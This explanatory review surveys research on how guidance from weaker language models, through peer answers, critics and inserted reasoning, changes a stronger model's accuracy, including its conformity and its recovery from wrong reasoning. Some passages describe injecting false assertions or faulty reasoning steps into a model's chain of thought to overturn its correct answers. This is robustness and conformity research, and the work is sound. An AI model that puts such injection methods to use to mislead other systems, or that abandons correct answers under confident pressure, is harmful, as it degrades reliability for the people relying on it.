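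If the guide proposes answers, the rates at which it corrects the target's wrong answers (a) and spoils its right ones (b) also depend on how often the target accepts its proposals. Suppose the guide is right on 30% of the questions the target gets wrong, and wrong on 20% of those the target gets right. If the target accepts 60% of the good corrections and 20% of the bad ones, a is 0.18 and b is 0.04, so guidance helps only if the target's accuracy without it is below the break-even point of 82%. If the target can't tell good corrections from bad ones and accepts 60% of both, b rises to 0.12 and the break-even accuracy falls to 60%.

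The rule's main weakness is that a and b depend on the target model, so rates measured on one model may not apply to another. *Opera* (2026), a study of critics for coding agents, found that stronger models solved more new tasks with feedback but also failed more often on tasks they would otherwise have solved. This may be because they act on feedback more readily, which would raise both rates.

A target with plenty of errors to repair may also gain nothing. In *A²utoLPBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 15.09% of a set of optimisation problems alone and 13.21% with another model as its critic, while several other targets improved. GPT-5.4 rarely revised its answers, and when it did, it tended to adjust numbers instead of fixing the faulty set-up. (The percentages are consistent with a drop from eight problems to seven out of 53.)

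The rates also depend on the strength of the guidance. ThinkLogit, for example, did worse at half strength than with no guidance. Some answers change on a second attempt regardless of the guide. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, found that six small models changed 10.3% of their right answers when simply asked to double-check. A fair measurement of a and b has to subtract these changes.

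### How much harm weaker models do

Guidance from weak models can hurt or help. An untrained adviser lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score on tax tasks, but in experiments by Jin and colleagues, the target model scored higher on IFEval with even the worst critiques than it did unaided.

*Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how often models corrected wrong answers and how often they abandoned right ones after seeing other models' answers. Three models answered each question alone, read one another's answers and revised their own. The study compared a group of three Gemma-3-12B copies with a group in which the weaker Qwen-7B replaced one copy. On 300 questions that required combining several facts, Qwen was 10.8 points less accurate than Gemma. Including Qwen raised the share of Gemma's wrong answers that became right by 9.67 points and the share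 of Gemma's right answers that became wrong by 9.25 points.

The net gain was only 1.17 points. These figures imply that Gemma was right about 45% of the time by itself. At the same rates, a target model that was right 70% of the time would have lost about 3.6 points.

Weaker partners did less damage in mathematics. Averaged over three pairings, they raised the repair rate by 7.3 points and the rate of spoiled answers by only 0.8, perhaps because calculations are easier for models to check. But accuracy rose by just half a point, because the target models had fewer errors to repair.

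In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025), groups of three models discussed 100 questions from each of three tests over two rounds, with five repetitions. The table shows how discussion changed the accuracy of the group's majority vote, in percentage points. CommonsenseQA, one of the three tests, covers everyday knowledge.

| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
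| Three GPT-4o-mini | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral 7B | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Three Llama 3.1 8B | −4.4 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| Two Llama 3.1 8B, one Mistral 7B | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |

Mistral was the weakest model on every test. Replacing one Llama with it roughly doubled the loss from discussion, so about half of that loss occurred even without a weaker member. With GPT-4o-mini, the extra loss was 1 to 3 points, which is within sampling noise. Some mixed groups improved. One GPT-4o-mini and two Llamas went from 88.4% to 92.8% on GSM8K, but this was still below the 93.2% that GPT-4o-mini scored alone.

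Scripting the peers' answers gives a cleaner measure of how a target model responds to right and wrong answers. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) had 23 open models of 14 to 70 billion parameters answer questions alone, then told them that other models had given a different answer.

| Change after seeing the peers' answer (%) | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
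|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers replaced by one wrong peer's answer | 11.2 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| Right answers replaced by four wrong peers' answer | 22.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 |
| Wrong answers corrected after four right peers agreed | 59.6 | 70.0 | 94.3 |

On MMLU the models were much more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, but on SimpleQA they had little basis for telling right answers from wrong ones. Some of the right answers they gave up were lucky guesses. When Hussain and Nielbo counted only right answers that the models had kept after one peer disagreed with a wrong answer, the models still gave up 14.7% on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA when four peers were wrong.

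*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports the opposite imbalance. Wrong peers increased harmful changes much more than right peers increased helpful ones. But its baseline was a group of peers who disagreed with one another, so its figures aren't directly comparable.

More accurate models are generally better at resisting wrong answers. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested 12 models against a unanimous wrong majority. Those that solved more than 70% of the questions alone followed the majority about 10% of the time, and about 5% when they reasoned step by step. But *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that every frontier model it tested conformed to some extent, mainly when the proposed answer was close to the model's own.

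Even a low rate of following wrong suggestions matters when the target is very accurate. Suppose a target is right 95% of the time on its own and follows 5% of wrong suggestions. If the guide is wrong on a fifth of the questions the target would get right, it turns 1% of the target's right answers into wrong ones. To make up for this, it must correct 19% of the target's errors.

Critics can do harm in the same way as peers. In *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026), language models criticised an automated search for good machine-learning settings. An 8-billion-parameter critic made the results worse on five of six datasets, and a 14-billion-parameter critic had almost no effect. A 70-billion-parameter critic was slightly harmful on five of the six, so the harm didn't shrink steadily with size. The study chose these datasets partly for the 8-billion-parameter critic's effect on them, so the results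 may overstate how often such a critic does damage.

### Starting from a wrong line of reasoning

*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) uses the term "Prefix Dominance Trap" for the difficulty of recovering from a poor opening. For each reasoning model, the researchers chose ten AIME 2024 problems that it solved only some of the time. They kept the first 15% of a failed solution and had the model continue from there 16 times. Accuracy was nearly 20 points lower than when the model started from scratch. The failed solutions were the model's own, so a weaker model's opening might do more or less damage.

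In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted complete wrong solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter model into the reasoning of related models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Without the insertions, the larger models averaged over 70% accuracy on five benchmarks. The wrong solutions reduced accuracy sharply. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped, but accuracy still reached at most about half its normal level. This is a harsh test because the inserted text already includes a final answer.

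*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) found that much smaller errors did little damage. The researchers chose 600 mathematics problems that all nine of their models could solve, and inserted a single wrong step into otherwise correct reasoning. In nearly all cases, most of a model's eight continuations still reached the right answer. The smallest model recovered least well, and errors near the start did the most damage. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps, when they could reason after each one.

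QwQ-32B could also take over disturbed reasoning from a much weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters. For 97.1% of problems, most of its answers were right, compared with 99.3% when it continued its own disturbed reasoning.

These results probably differ because the amount of wrong text and the difficulty of the problems varied. A target that reliably solves a problem can recover from one bad step. But a guide is most useful on problems the target can't reliably solve, where recovery is also hardest.

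A model that is good at solving problems may still fail to recover from wrong guidance. Li and Goyal interrupted 15 models with part of each model's own reasoning about a different question, using problems that all of them normally solved. AM-Thinking-32B, the best of them at mathematics, recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4%. Models recovered least often when the interruption came at the very start. Most recovered much more often when it came after their first paragraph, which usually restated the question, so a guide's text may be safer after the target has restated the problem.

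Training seems to explain some of this variation. When Li and Goyal trained small models on correct solutions from AM-Thinking-32B, the small models became poor at recovering too. Reinforcement learning then removed the weakness, perhaps because it exposed them to failed attempts and rewarded them for recovering.

### Why a capable model follows bad guidance

In most of a language model's training text, a passage that sets up an equation goes on to solve it, so a wrong start makes a wrong continuation more likely. Yang and colleagues examined 30 cases in which a 70-billion-parameter model failed after they inserted a short passage about an unrelated question. The model continued the unrelated reasoning in 28 of them. It rechecked itself in 29, but only within that line of reasoning, and did not notice that it was solving the wrong problem.

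The guide's style also matters. Von Recum and colleagues found that models often expressed doubt just after a disturbance to their reasoning, which helped them recover. When another model rewrote the reasoning in a more assertive style without changing its content, the models expressed doubt about half as often as usual, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. A guide that writes confidently may therefore make the target less likely to check its work, even where the guide is right.

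Models also treat a stated answer as evidence. Hu and Qu inserted six lines asserting a wrong answer, such as "The answer is B", without attributing them to anyone. This overturned 66.5% of their models' right answers, and attributing the lines to a panel of experts raised the figure to 79.4%. In a separate test with two of the models, unlabeled assertions overturned 97.0% of right answers, and labeling the same lines as an unrelated random string lowered this to 52.0%. The models had between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may be less affected.

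Following another model can be reasonable when the target is usually wrong on its own. The models in Hussain and Nielbo's study, for example, answered only 9.4% of SimpleQA questions correctly alone. But a target often has no way to assess how reliable its guide is.

A target is more likely to follow a wrong suggestion from a guide trained on similar text, because the two models tend to assign high probability to the same errors. Hu and Qu's models followed wrong suggestions somewhat more often when the suggested answer was their own second choice (66.5%) than when it was a random wrong option (60.7%). If the guide makes the same mistake as the target, their agreement may also make the target more confident in the wrong answer.

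### Consulting the guide only when the target is uncertain

One defence is to use the smaller model's guidance only where the larger model is likely to be wrong. Suppose the larger model is right on 95% of all questions but on only 60% of the tenth where it is least confident. Suppose also that guidance corrects 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. Guiding it on every question then lowers overall accuracy by 3.75 percentage points, while guiding it only on the least confident tenth raises overall accuracy by 0.5 points.

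Nudging and sparse junction steering apply this idea to individual tokens. How much they help depends on how well the target model's confidence predicts its accuracy, and they can't correct errors the target makes confidently.

The program also has to measure confidence before the target sees the guidance. When Hu and Qu's models switched to a wrong answer, they gave it an average probability of 0.92. The bare assertions also overturned between 52% and 70% of the right answers that initially had a probability above 0.99. This is a reason to withhold guidance from a confident target instead of relying on it to reject wrong guidance. However, simple confidence filters didn't reliably separate harmful changes from helpful ones, so this kind of gate needs testing on the task it will be used for.

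### Telling the target that it may ignore the guide

Instructions have not worked well. Wynn and colleagues told each model that it would earn a payoff only for a correct answer, but the models still abandoned right answers about as often as without this instruction, and in many cases more often. Yang and colleagues told their models to look for and correct mistakes, which changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 points.

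Hussain and Nielbo found that prompts that made models less likely to accept wrong answers from peers also made them less likely to accept right ones. The strongest of these prompts asked the model to reflect on its answer. On MMLU, the share of right answers the models kept rose by 7.9 points, but the share of corrections they accepted fell by 15.3 points.

This tradeoff can still be worthwhile for a very accurate target. If the guide is right on 30% of the target's errors and wrong on 20% of its right answers, the reflection prompt would be worth using only when the target is right more than 74% of the time.

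Training has a similar drawback. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) trained models to continue from the openings of failed attempts. The models became better at recovering from misleading reasoning and slightly worse at using correct reasoning, though the loss was small compared with the gain.

### Keeping the first answer unless a check favours the revision

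A check can help the target reject bad guidance while keeping most good guidance. Suppose guidance corrects 20% of the target's wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. A test then accepts 90% of right revisions and 20% of wrong ones, and the system keeps the original answer whenever the test rejects a revision. With the test, guidance corrects 18% of wrong answers and spoils 1% of right ones. The break-even accuracy, above which guidance hurts the target more than it helps, rises from 80% to about 95%. A target that is right 95% of the time therefore roughly breaks even instead of losing 3.75 percentage points.

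The target model can sometimes check the guidance itself. Hussain and Nielbo had models work through each question before choosing between their own answer and their peers'. On MMLU subjects where a model can derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics, the models kept their right answers 7.2 points more often and accepted corrections 9.6 points more often. Working through the question made little difference on subjects that depend on recall. On GPQA, it helped models resist wrong answers from peers but also made them reject more corrections, probably because these models rarely completed the derivations correctly.

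A check that doesn't depend on the target's knowledge, such as running a program or consulting a reliable source, might work more widely. Hussain and Nielbo suggest this but didn't test it.

### Choosing a guide with different errors

Two guides with the same accuracy can have opposite effects on the target's accuracy. Suppose the target is right 80% of the time and the guide 60%, and the target accepts 60% of right corrections and 20% of wrong ones. If the two models' errors are independent, guidance raises the target's accuracy by 0.8 points. If the guide is right only on questions the target already gets right, it can't correct any of the target's errors, and guidance lowers accuracy by 4 points.

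Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or use the same base architecture. More accurate models also share more errors, so a more accurate guide's mistakes may be more like the target's.

Models from different developers can still make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the usual range among human forecasters is about 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because all forecasters tend to be wrong about a surprising event.

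*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* gives some direct evidence that different reasoning helps. Several attempts by the same model ran in parallel and exchanged short summaries as they went. On the problems with poor openings, this cut a 14-billion-parameter model's drop in score from 19.9 points to 7.8. On four ordinary benchmarks, attempts scored higher on average when they received the four least similar summaries than when they received the four most similar. The difference was 2.8 points for a 7-billion-parameter model, 0.3 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 1.0 for QwQ-32B.

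Those summaries came from equally capable attempts, so the experiment doesn't show how much difference is worth having if it comes with lower accuracy. To choose a weaker guide, a developer would need to compare its errors with the target's on problems with known answers and check which of its suggestions the target accepts.
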